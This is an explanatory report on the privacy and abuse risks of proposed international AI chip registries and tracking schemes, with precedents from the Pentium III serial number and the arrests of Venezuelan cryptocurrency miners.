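# Privacy and misuse risks of international AI chip tracking, and ways to limit it to large operators

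## What chip tracking records and whose privacy it touches

AI chip tracking means keeping records of who has the processors that train and run artificial intelligence, where they are and, in some schemes, what computations they perform. International tracking would share these records across borders so that one government could check on chips in another's territory. No worldwide system exists. The United States already collects some of this information from exporters, and researchers, legislators and chipmakers have proposed ways to collect more. The proposals differ greatly in what they would record, and their privacy risks depend mostly on that difference.

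### Chips, clusters and cloud providers

An AI chip is a processor built for the large-scale parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The H100, from the US company Nvidia, is the usual point of comparison. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for high-end processors meant for data centres. That excludes consumer chips, the graphics processors in gaming computers, but these can also be used for AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes customers who bought gaming processors in bulk and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

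A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system, usually inside one data centre because communication over longer distances reduces efficiency. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s to train its models. Organisations that do not own enough chips can rent them from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time over the internet. A neocloud is a cloud provider whose main business is renting out AI chips. When a chip is rented, its holder and its user are different, and a record that identifies one may not identify the other.

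### Why governments want to track chips

Export control is the most immediate reason to track chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, justifies them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on the grounds that such chips help to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. A BIS licence specifies where a chip may go but provides no ongoing evidence of where it is, and O'Gara and colleagues point to signs of large-scale diversion, the movement of chips to people or places not authorised to have them. They suggest that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling to third countries that the United States might otherwise add to its restrictions, but concede that governments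 would need extremely high confidence in the checks before relaxing any controls.

Chip records could also help officials identify who is training very large models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator with no independent source has to rely on the developer's own figure. A record of who has large clusters would at least narrow down who could be training such a model.

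The same difficulty is greater for treaties, because each party fears that the others are cheating. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which inspectors track through paperwork and site visits from the mine to the enrichment plant. They acknowledge that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation that detectors at a border could pick up. Chip control would therefore rely more on paperwork and on signals from the chips themselves.

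### Three kinds of record

An ownership record identifies who holds a chip. A chip registry is a ledger of these records, updated whenever chips change hands, and one proposal would make it international. Ownership records alone show how much computing capacity a party has and roughly how much it spent. They do not show what the chips are used for, such as training a model or serving a chatbot, or whether they are in use at all.

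Location records come from location verification, which is any check that a chip is where its holder declared it to be. An inspector can visit, software can report a network address, or a server can time how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Export rules depend largely on which country a chip is in, so a location accurate to a few hundred kilometres may be enough to apply them. An inspector needs a street address, which intrudes much more on a private owner.

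Workload records describe what a chip runs, and they vary the most in how much they reveal. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip could count only arithmetic operations, traffic to memory and traffic to other chips. Those totals would indicate the size of a job and whether many chips were working on it together, without exposing its content. The most intrusive kind of monitor reads the chip's memory, which holds the model and its users' data. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much access a monitor needs to tell one type of work from another, but they note that more access raises the risk of leaks. For cloud providers, Sastry and colleagues favour using what the provider can already see, such as hours of chip time, types of chip and how the chips are connected.

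The records reveal far more when combined, and some designs combine them from the start. A timed location check works only if the checker knows which chip replied. O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose that each chip sign its reply with a secret key and that a registry hold the matching public key alongside the ownership record. Together, ownership and location records show who has computing power and where. Adding dates shows how fast a company or country is building. Adding workload records shows which organisation ran a large training job, at which site and in which weeks. Sastry and colleagues warn that concentrated stores of such information would attract bad actors, a risk that remains even if the government keeping the records is scrupulous.

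### Who has something to lose

Most people think first of individuals when they think of privacy, though individuals own few of the chips at issue. Sastry and colleagues observe that people use computation in their political, intellectual and medical lives, so monitoring it could expose any of these. They add that most of the mechanisms they discuss target corporate developers. The danger to individuals grows if a scheme covers consumer chips, or if a government wants a list of chip owners. A person who runs a model at home keeps their questions out of any company's logs, and police could use a registry of home chips to find the households that can do this. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that chip monitoring would add much to what authoritarian governments already do with facial recognition and internet censorship. That is plausible for most people, but less convincing for the few who run their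 own hardware to escape such surveillance.

Customers who rent chips do not appear in an ownership registry, because the cloud provider is the holder. They become visible when the provider has to report on them. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for exporting chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. An exporter using that route must give BIS a list of "remote end users" located in, or with an ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The recipient of the chips must also run know-your-customer checks to establish who is renting them. The rule's preamble sets no minimum rental for the list, so it could include small customers as well as large ones. BIS expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year,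 but a single application can cover a data centre with many tenants. Tenants also worry that the provider itself could copy their work.

Chip tracking could expose companies' trade secrets. AI developers have become less willing to publish how much computing power went into a model, and Sastry and colleagues contrast OpenAI's openness about GPT-2 with its reticence about GPT-4. Competitors can use that figure to estimate the cost of catching up. Cloud providers disclose little about the location and capacity of their data centres, and they spend heavily on guarding them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that leaks also matter for safety, because leaked details would help rivals advance and the fear of leaks would give developers a reason to hurry.

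States have military and security computing to protect. O'Gara and colleagues expect that tracking would have to cover government chips to reduce misuse, but disclosures about these chips are the most sensitive, and spies already target computing hardware. An agreement on military AI would check very little if it left out military data centres, but including them would require each government to show a rival what it guards most closely.

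### What data-protection law covers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects living individuals. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR* defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its examples include home addresses, location data and internet addresses, but not company registration numbers. Recital 14 of the regulation, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, also excludes a company's name and contact details from the law's protection. An entry stating that a corporation holds 100,000 H100s is therefore not normally personal data, even if publishing it would do great harm. To protect such information, a corporation has to rely on trade-secret law and any confidentiality rules in the tracking scheme, while a defence ministry has to rely on the terms its government negotiates.

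The line between company data and personal data is less clear for small businesses. According to the European Commission, information about a one-person company may count as personal data if it identifies the person behind it. The GDPR would probably protect the data of a freelance developer who trades under their own name and registers four chips at a home address. It would probably also protect the personal details of an employee whom a large company names as its registry contact, but not the company's other information. Among customers who rent chips, the GDPR covers individuals but not companies.

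The European Commission says that separate pieces of information that together identify someone are personal data under the GDPR. The GDPR also covers coded or encrypted data if its holder can trace it back to a person. A chip's serial number and signal timing would therefore be personal data when held by a registry that can link the serial number to a householder, even if the registry replaced names with codes.

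The GDPR lets public authorities process personal data where EU or national law gives them a task that requires it, but limits what they can use the data for, how much they can collect and how long they can keep it. A statute could thus create a register of individual chip owners, but the authority would have to justify each item in it and could not freely reuse the list for, say, tax investigations. The regulation has gaps where limits on chip tracking are most likely to be needed. It does not cover national security, which is the stated purpose of much of the tracking. It applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, but it does not protect a dissident whose own government, outside the EU, keeps a list of its residents' chips.

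### Measuring a chip's power

A rule that separates large holders from small ones needs a unit. A plain count of chips is a poor one, because models differ so much in speed. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2023 as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Manufacturers count that step as two operations, so the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts different formats on a common scale. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts.

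One trap lies in the datasheet. Some chips can skip over zeros in the data, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers like to advertise the faster rate that results. The BIS definition ignores it. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and half that without, or 1,979 trillion. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure without sparsity is 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 again gives 15,832. The slower plug-in card that Nvidia sells under the same name scores 12,104. In 2023, BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. The January 2026 rule on exports to China still uses TPP. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and also limits their memory bandwidth.

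TPP describes a product, and it becomes information about a holder only when someone adds up the TPP of the holder's chips. US regulations already require applicants for licences to export AI hardware to total the TPP of every chip in each item, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile. Some export rules apply only at or above a set volume.

### Four chips at home and 100,000 in a data centre

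A researcher with a four-chip H100 server at home has 63,328 TPP. An operator with 100,000 of the same chips has about 1.58 billion TPP, 25,000 times as much. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 peaks at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and achieves 30 per cent of that in training. At that rate, the operator would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the 2023 executive order in about 39 days, and the researcher would take roughly 2,700 years.

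| Record | Researcher with 4 chips | Operator with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | A named person owns costly and unusual equipment | Total capacity, approximate investment and, with dates, rate of growth |
| Where they are | A home address, if the reading is precise | The data-centre sites and the capacity at each |
| What they run | Working hours, from the times when the chips are busy; private files, if the monitor can read memory | Size and timing of training runs; the model or tenants' data, if the monitor can read memory |
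| All three | A profile of one person's home and work | A detailed picture of a company's AI programme |

The same field on a form therefore affects the two holders differently, and it also reveals different amounts that outsiders couldn't already learn. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the operator's chips alone need up to 70 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite. The researcher's server draws up to 2.8 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and can go unnoticed outside the house. A registry covering both would reveal more new information about the researcher, who matters less to its purpose, than about the operator.

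That is a strong argument for exempting one researcher, but it does not extend to many researchers together, since 25,000 of them would own as many chips as the operator. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues judged that training across a massively scattered set of chips was not yet technically feasible, but they saw no fundamental obstacle to linking many gaming processors with some loss of performance. Smugglers do not need to train across scattered chips, because buyers can acquire chips four at a time and ship them all to one building. An exemption for small holders therefore depends on someone being able to notice when this happens.

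## The proposal for an international chip registry

If every chip sale were recorded in a shared registry, officials could see that one buyer had collected a thousand chips four at a time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a registry as part of a system that would let governments check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022.) Sastry and colleagues took up the idea in 2024 as one of twelve ways to use computing power in AI policy. They did not recommend it outright. They held different views about which of the twelve, if any, were desirable, and they listed three questions for governments to settle before building a registry.

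### From the factory to the ledger

The record begins at the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide in 2023 that could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or below. That is few enough for an international group of governments to monitor the production lines and count the chips. A dishonest manufacturer might still make "ghost chips", which Sastry and colleagues compare to home-made guns without serial numbers. They think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could guard against it by fitting instruments to the machinery or looking for undeclared purchases of materials.

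Each chip then needs a unique identifier. Manufacturers often already burn a serial number into the chip, and an inspector can read it electronically or from the hardware itself. An identifier that a smuggler cannot copy or erase is harder to make, and Sastry and colleagues leave open how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a device by its tiny manufacturing irregularities.

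Silicon wafers go from the factory to other plants that cut them into chips and package them. This part of the industry is less concentrated, so Shavit wants a secure handover at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes missing. After packaging, producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer until the chip reaches its final owner. What Shavit calls a chip-owner directory would then list the owner's name beside the chip's identifier. The owner would have to report later resales and breakages, and claiming to have lost a large number of chips would trigger an investigation.

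Audits test whether the ledger is accurate. An inspector picks chips at random from the directory and asks the owner to produce them. A matching serial number confirms that the owner still has the chip. If the owner cannot produce it, the ledger shows who was last responsible for it. Sastry and colleagues expect officials to use that record to assign liability for diversion. The inspector can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which security-conscious owners may prefer.

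Shavit's inspectors would check how chips were used as well as who owned them. Each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would save a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, and the owner would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors could compare the two to detect training that broke the rules.

### How many chips inspectors would check

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small random sample. Suppose that an owner misuses 10 per cent of its chips and that examining a misused chip always reveals the misuse. One random check then has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that every one of *n* checks misses it is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one misused chip is:

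1 − 0.9ⁿ

For 44 checks this comes to 99 per cent, and 43 fall just short. The size of the stock hardly matters. Forty-four checks are enough whether the owner has 10,000 chips or a million, as long as the misused share is the same. Smaller shares need more checks:

| Share of listed chips misused | Random checks for a 99 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 44 |
| 1 per cent | 459 |
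| 0.1 per cent | 4,603 |

Shavit's formula also accounts for the chance that a chip kept no trace of the forbidden work. He assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, at random times. A chip that worked on the model for 30 days then has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. This raises the number of checks needed from 44 to 47. Chips therefore have to save a fingerprint only occasionally and keep it until an inspector asks for it, rather than send inspectors a constant stream of data.

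The second is that a rule usually concerns training runs above a fixed size, and a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock. Shavit's example is a run of about 10²⁵ operations, which would occupy at least 314 H100s for a year. If the owner had 1,000 chips, seven checks a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. The same chance would require 771 checks for an owner with 100,000 chips and about 77,000 for one with 10 million.

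Someone with four H100s would take almost 80 years to finish the same run, so an inspector enforcing that rule has no reason to visit them unless they are pooling chips with others. To address pooling, Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as if they had one owner and sampling from all of them. He estimated that this would take 232,000 checks a year for 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

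There are now more chips than Shavit assumed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. With the rest of Shavit's estimate unchanged, that would require about 470 inspectors, still a modest number for an international agency.

### Chips missing from the list

The sampling works only if the register is complete. If an owner with 100,000 chips misuses 10,000 and keeps half of those off the register, the share of misused chips on it falls to about 5 per cent, and 44 checks have a 91 per cent chance of finding one. If the owner keeps all 10,000 off the register, no number of checks will find any. Recording every large holder's name therefore matters far more than recording detailed data about each chip.

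No such list exists today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. In *chip smuggling*, the research group Epoch AI added up allegations of chips diverted or missing by the end of 2025 and reached a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and Epoch AI treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower bound. Even so, a registry that copied the original buyers' names from old invoices could begin with many wrong entries.

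Shavit recognised that governments might never locate some of the chips sold before a registry began, but expected those chips to matter less as newer ones overtook them. The old chips may stay important for longer than he hoped. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so an evader could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and exceed a legal threshold unnoticed. The paper still rates a registry as a strong defence against training spread over many sites, because such training is less efficient and needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to supply from unregistered chips alone.

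### Three questions to settle first

Sastry and colleagues ask which privacy interests chip tracking could infringe, how corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse the information, and how far a scheme could exempt small consumers and concentrate on large operators. They want governments to weigh the answers against the benefits before committing to a registry. They partly answer these questions in a later discussion of risks and safeguards, which covers all twelve of their policy ideas, not just the registry.

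To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues mainly advise officials to ask only for the information they need, use secure channels and limit who can see the results. They also hope for technology that would give a regulator only a yes-or-no answer about compliance. They warn most strongly about spying on reports of how much computing power each developer uses. A regulator that pooled these reports would know the state of the most advanced AI work, and the collection would attract both commercial and government espionage. Even an employee who moved from the regulator to a rival developer could take valuable knowledge with them.

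An ownership ledger would reveal less than usage reports, but the warning still applies in a weaker form. An international ledger would cover companies from many countries, so breaking into it once would give a thief information that currently takes many separate operations to collect.

Sastry and colleagues say less about corrupt or oppressive governments. They warn that powerful actors, including companies, may try to use the state's authority for their own ends, and that centralised power has a history of suppressing dissent and entrenching inequality. They do not examine how an official might abuse a chip registry in particular, but some possible abuses are easy to foresee. An official could sell a company's purchase history to its competitor. A government could look up which opposition newspaper or human-rights group owns a server, and seize it. If a sale became valid only when the registrar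 recorded it, the registrar could ruin a business by delaying the paperwork.

Sastry and colleagues recommend statutory limits on which controls regulators can impose, what information they can demand and whom the rules cover. They also recommend procedural protections, such as public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, consumer advocates inside the regulator, judicial review and published reports. They would use such controls only against harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, which would rule out ordinary law enforcement. They want officials to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.

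The procedural protections, which Sastry and colleagues describe as domestic measures, are sensible in a country with independent courts but of little use against an oppressive government, which controls both the courts and the inspectors. In an international registry, the protection would have to come from the design of the shared database. For example, member states could be allowed to submit specific queries but not to obtain whole lists. Even that would not protect residents from their own government if that government collected the entries before passing them to the registry.

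### How small is small?

Sastry and colleagues are more confident about exemptions. The first of their five safeguards is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A registry of data-centre chips would therefore exclude almost all of the world's computers. When they wrote, renting enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million, which is beyond any consumer, university laboratory or start-up.

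Shavit gives an ethical reason for the same limit. Small models can also do harm, but policing them through hardware would mean watching how private citizens use their own computers, which he considers unacceptable. He adds that a system that cannot monitor small-scale training would give an authoritarian government less to abuse.

An exemption for consumer chips would not cover a researcher who keeps four H100s at home, because the H100 is a data-centre chip. That researcher would need an exemption based on quantity. Sastry and colleagues allow for one by suggesting that the duty be limited to specific chips "or volumes of chips". Shavit would exempt individuals who buy data-centre chips as long as they account for a small fraction of the total. He would also like to exempt some chips used in education and small-scale research from monitoring, because compliance would be prohibitively expensive.

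Exempting even a small fraction of chips could leave a lot of computing power unregistered. One per cent of 10 million H100s is 100,000 chips, which together, at full theoretical speed, could complete Shavit's run of about 10²⁵ operations in little more than a day. If the exemption covered only 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 chips, the same run would take nearly four months. Nobody is likely to gather every exempt chip in the world, but the calculation shows why a rule has to limit both the number of chips per holder and the total that escapes registration.

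A government that exempts holders of up to 1,000 chips also gives up the most dependable way of noticing them. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Tracking chips from the factory can work at those smaller sites because it does not depend on the size of the building. An exemption for four or eight chips weakens detection much less, since an evader would need over a hundred separate purchases to collect 1,000.

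### The comparison with borders and cash

Sastry and colleagues argue that a registry need not be a drastic step, because governments already track many economic transactions and people who cross borders. They cite a US rule that requires a business receiving more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or several related ones, to file a form with the Internal Revenue Service.

The cash rule is a good precedent for leaving small users out. It applies only above a fixed amount, puts the duty on businesses, and counts related payments together so that customers cannot avoid it by paying in instalments. A chip registry would need the same provision against split purchases. However, while a seller can add up its own customer's payments, a buyer who takes four chips from each of 25 dealers stays below the threshold in every dealer's records. To detect this, someone has to compare those records,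 so the dealers must identify even their exempt customers. They could keep the names themselves and disclose them only in an investigation, instead of sending them all to a central ledger.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A cash report describes a completed payment, whereas a registry entry identifies property the owner still has and where officials could seize it. Cash reports go to the business's own government, but an international registry would share its entries, or at least answers drawn from them, with other governments, some of them hostile. One kind of tracking also does not make another harmless, especially if officials can combine the two. A government that already has travel and payment records would learn more from a list of chip owners than one without those records.

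The cash rule's $10,000 threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so as prices rise the duty covers purchases of lower real value. An exemption fixed in TPP would shrink in a similar way as chips get faster. A limit of 160,000 TPP would exempt someone with ten H100s, but only three chips that are each three times as powerful. Raising the limit in step with chip speeds would prevent this, but because better algorithms allow the same amount of computing to produce more capable models, the exemption would then cover people able to build more capable models. The yearly review that Sastry and colleagues propose would at least require officials to choose openly between these pressures.

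### Registry proposals since 2025

Registries have become a standard part of plans for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such plans and marked seven as including a registry of chip locations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term because so few factories make advanced chips. The three questions from 2024 have received less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly exclude consumer chips and legal, commercial and sovereignty problems from their analysis. Their finding that tracking is technically sufficient therefore does not settle whether a government could run it without abuse.

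Some designs limit the information they collect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to register only state-of-the-art chips and to take the reports from producers, sellers and resellers, on the grounds that these companies are well able to track their sales. Participating states could also share some information about data centres and cloud computing jobs, but only in limited, aggregated form. This closely follows the 2024 advice on scope and privacy. Registering only state-of-the-art chips protects people with gaming computers, but it would not by itself exempt someone who owns a few of the best chips.

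*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. International inspectors could check a limited sample of these. If the declared list omits 10 per cent of sales, an inspector who draws 44 sales at random and looks for each buyer on the list has a 99 per cent chance of finding an omission. The inspectors must be able to draw from all the records, but they don't need to take away a full copy. This would better protect trade secrets, but it would not restrain the national authorities, which would still use the records themselves.

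Other designs would collect much more data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could halt the training of dangerous models worldwide. A central database would store each chip's serial number, past and present owners, location and declared purpose. Software would flag chips that reported activity from an unexpected region or ran for more hours than their declared project required. These checks need regular reports from the chips, so the database would hold workload and location records as well as ownership records.

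Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that governments could deny non-compliant actors firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity or an internet connection. An oppressive government could use the same powers to cut off a critic who had misfiled a form. Their design requires registration based on a chip's power, with no minimum number of chips per owner, so the researcher with four H100s would have to declare what they were for. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose privacy-preserving hardware to prove what a chip has computed, but that would not hide the owner's name or address from the people who run the database.

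A registry can also record how chips are used without recording who owns them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one that data-centre operators would keep themselves, listing for each job whether it trained or ran a model, which model and project it belonged to, and how large it was. In its simplest form, this registry offers weak assurance, because an operator could split one large job into several that look small. It also exposes information about customers and research plans that an ownership ledger would leave out.

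The undated proposal *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* describes a non-profit organisation that would keep a register of the creation, transfer, rental and destruction of chips. States and other "relevant stakeholders" could query the register, and the organisation would decide who those stakeholders are. Much of the risk of misuse depends on that decision. If a government could ask for every chip rented by people of a certain nationality, it could use the register to monitor them. Recording rentals would also cover the many small customers who own no chips.

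*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite of exempting small holders. It recommends that states limit direct sales to small buyers and promote cloud access instead, arguing that selling chips to many small actors would make the hardware much harder to bring under control later. It also calls for location tracking that the holder cannot switch off. Under this plan, a ledger would list fewer private individuals because fewer of them would have chips. But a researcher with a server at home would become a cloud customer, and the cloud company would hold a record of the work that a government could order it to hand over.

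## Processor serial numbers and registers of cryptocurrency miners

Companies and governments have already made other kinds of computing hardware identifiable. Intel gave every Pentium III processor a readable serial number in 1999. Venezuela and Russia later made people register the machines they used to mine cryptocurrency. These cases offer some evidence of how officials treat small owners and how much officials can find out without a register.

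### The Pentium III serial number

Intel announced in January 1999 that it would write a unique number into each Pentium III at the factory. Of the number's 96 bits, 32 identified the type of processor and 64 the individual chip. Any program on the computer could read the number with one processor instruction. The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000) reproduces a document that Intel sent to computer makers in March 1999. According to Intel, the chip did not broadcast the number, and a website could read it only by sending software to the visitor's computer. Businesses could use the number to track their computers, and online shops could use it as an extra check on who was logging in.

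Websites could already recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files that a site leaves on a visitor's computer, but one site couldn't use another's cookies to identify a visitor. Every site would have received the same processor number, so sites that compared their records could have tracked a person across all of them. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union likened the number to a Social Security number. In his *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* for Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), Brian Gladman worried about people who use pseudonyms to speak freely under repressive governments. Anyone who could read the number could link two pseudonyms used on the same computer.

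Intel originally planned to leave the serial number readable by default. Users could turn it off, but it would come back on at each restart. On 25 January the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International began a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Within hours, Intel promised software that would keep the number off unless the owner turned it on, according to *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The boycotters replied that websites could still refuse entry to anyone who kept it off. They met Intel executives for two hours that week and, as Tech Monitor reported, came away unsatisfied.

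### Weaknesses in the off switch

Gladman found a gap in Intel's design. Intel advised computer makers to leave the number readable in the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer, and to let a separate utility turn it off as Windows loaded. Any installed program could have part of its code run during Windows start-up and read the number before the utility acted. Computerworld reported that the German magazine *c't* had described another route. Some computers reset the processor when they woke from sleep, which made the number readable again. Intel answered that its utility checked the setting every 15 seconds and would turn the number back off, but a program needed only one instruction to read the number and could easily do so between checks.

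Intel did not fully control the serial number's default setting either. In CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Junkbusters' president, Jason Catlett, complained that the decision had always belonged to the computer makers. IBM and Dell were stricter than Intel and shipped machines with the number disabled, according to Oldfield (1999) in *Network*.

Gladman expected the utility to deter honest software companies but not hackers, police or intelligence agencies. He thought British law would almost certainly make it a crime to read the number against the owner's wishes, but noted that the law often exempts the agencies most likely to try. Owners of AI chips would face a similar problem because the GDPR does not cover national security.

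The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought the number would also fail at its main purpose, because a website could not tell a genuine number from one made up by altered software. In *Intel's Processor ID* (1999), he predicted that wrongdoers would fake their numbers while ordinary users lost their privacy. The signed replies that O'Gara and colleagues propose for AI chips would make forgery much harder. But these replies would also stop ordinary owners from giving a false number, so an honest owner's privacy would depend entirely on who may request a reply from the chip.

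Schneier saw one good use for the serial numbers, a public list of stolen processors, but Intel had ruled it out. Buyers could check a chip against the list, as they do with a used car, and stolen chips would become almost impossible to sell. Such a list is attractive for AI chips because it would contain only missing chips and no lawful owner's name. It would not fully replace a registry, however, because a smuggler who bought chips legally would never report them stolen, and someone would still have to discover that they were gone.

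### Serial numbers for servers only

Intel abandoned the number after one generation. In April 2000 an anonymous Intel source said in McCullagh's *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (2000) that the benefits did not outweigh the "bad rep". Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy groups had caused it. Another likely reason, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), is that hardly anyone used the number. A Microsoft spokesman knew of no software company that had used it. The boycott probably worked quickly because the feature mattered little to Intel, so campaigners should not expect the same result against a tracking duty that a government considers vital. The change also did not help existing owners, since Intel kept the number in the Pentium III, as Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) noted.

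Processor serial numbers later returned in a narrower form. Intel's Xeon server processors have had a Protected Processor Inventory Number since the Ivy Bridge generation, according to Phoronix's *Convenient Intel PPIN Reporting To Come With Linux 5.18*, and AMD has an equivalent. Data-centre staff use the number to find a faulty processor among thousands, and the processor can be traced to a factory and production run. *x86/sysfs* (Luck, 2022), a change that an Intel engineer proposed to the Linux operating system, states that Intel enables the number only on server processors. Some desktop and laptop processors contain it too, for the manufacturer's stock control, but the firmware in finished computers locks it off. On servers, Linux shows the number only to an administrator. When Linux adopted the change, Luck (2022), in *topology/sysfs*, attributed this limit to lingering unease about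 serial numbers.

PPIN is a working example of an identifier that leaves consumers out. The manufacturer decides which products have it, so ordinary buyers don't have to apply for an exemption or find a setting. As a model for AI chips, it would not help a researcher with four H100s, which is a drawback of any exemption for consumer chips. Much also depends on the equipment maker. Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* explains how administrators can turn the number on, but notes that some machines hide the setting and have it on already. Lenovo also warns that numbers may repeat between different series of processor, so a registry that used them would need to record the model as well.

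### Arrests of miners in Venezuela

Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by running computers that do the calculations behind a digital currency. Their main running cost is electricity, which Venezuela's price controls had made almost free. In 2016, the American libertarian magazine Reason interviewed more than a dozen miners and users for *The Secret, Dangerous World of Venezuelan Bitcoin Mining*. Many used their coins to buy food and other goods from abroad. A photography teacher kept five machines in a soundproofed room and used the income to import medicine for his mother's liver disease.

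Joel Padrón owned a courier business in the city of Valencia and ran mining computers in its office. By his account, two officers of SEBIN, the secret police, arrived on 14 March 2016 and said that power-company workers had detected high electricity use at the address. He spent the next three and a half months in a detention-centre cell with 12 other men. Mining was legal, so the authorities charged him with electricity theft and with importing the computers without proper papers. Padrón says he had the papers. If so, they did not protect him, and an honest entry in a chip registry might not protect an owner from similar officers.

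Padrón says that around the same time, SEBIN officers told another miner to pay them or go to jail "just like your friend". Several other people told Reason that they knew of miners SEBIN had extorted. Reason sympathises with the miners, and much of its evidence comes from them or from people who would not give their names. The arrests are better established, since Latin American Post and the Venezuelan news site CriptoNoticias both reported the two in Valencia.

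Electricity readings also exposed other miners. Luis León, a business student who mined bitcoin, told Latin American Post that two brothers had made a "big mistake" by keeping all their machines in one house, which used 20 times as much power as normal. Miners learned to spread their machines over several addresses. One of Reason's interviewees hid his in the poorest neighbourhoods of Caracas, where he thought the police were unlikely to look.

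Miners also had to worry about who knew they were mining. Padrón's landlord discovered his machines and demanded help setting up some of his own. After Padrón's arrest, the moderators of a Facebook group with more than 7,000 members hid the group from search results and screened newcomers for infiltrators. Some members joined under false names.

The arrests resumed in January 2017, when police detained four people in the town of Charallave. According to an official's statement in Reason's *Four Bitcoin Miners Arrested in Venezuela*, they had run more than 300 mining computers and disrupted the local electricity supply. Bitcoin Magazine's *Venezuela Seems to Be Cracking Down on Bitcoin* counted eight arrests in three cities within two weeks, some of them of people who had only sold mining machines. By then three law-enforcement agencies had arrested miners, as Reason reported, and a bank was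 closing the account of the country's main bitcoin exchange. The exchange's founder linked this reaction to the discovery of a site with 11,000 machines, which suggests that a few large operators can cause trouble for everyone who owns the same equipment.

### Venezuela's register

All these arrests came before Venezuela made miners register in 2018, so the secret police could not have used the register to find the miners. They needed only electricity readings and word of mouth. Leaving small owners out of a register would not have protected Padrón, and a government does not need a register to extort the owners of machines that use a lot of electricity.

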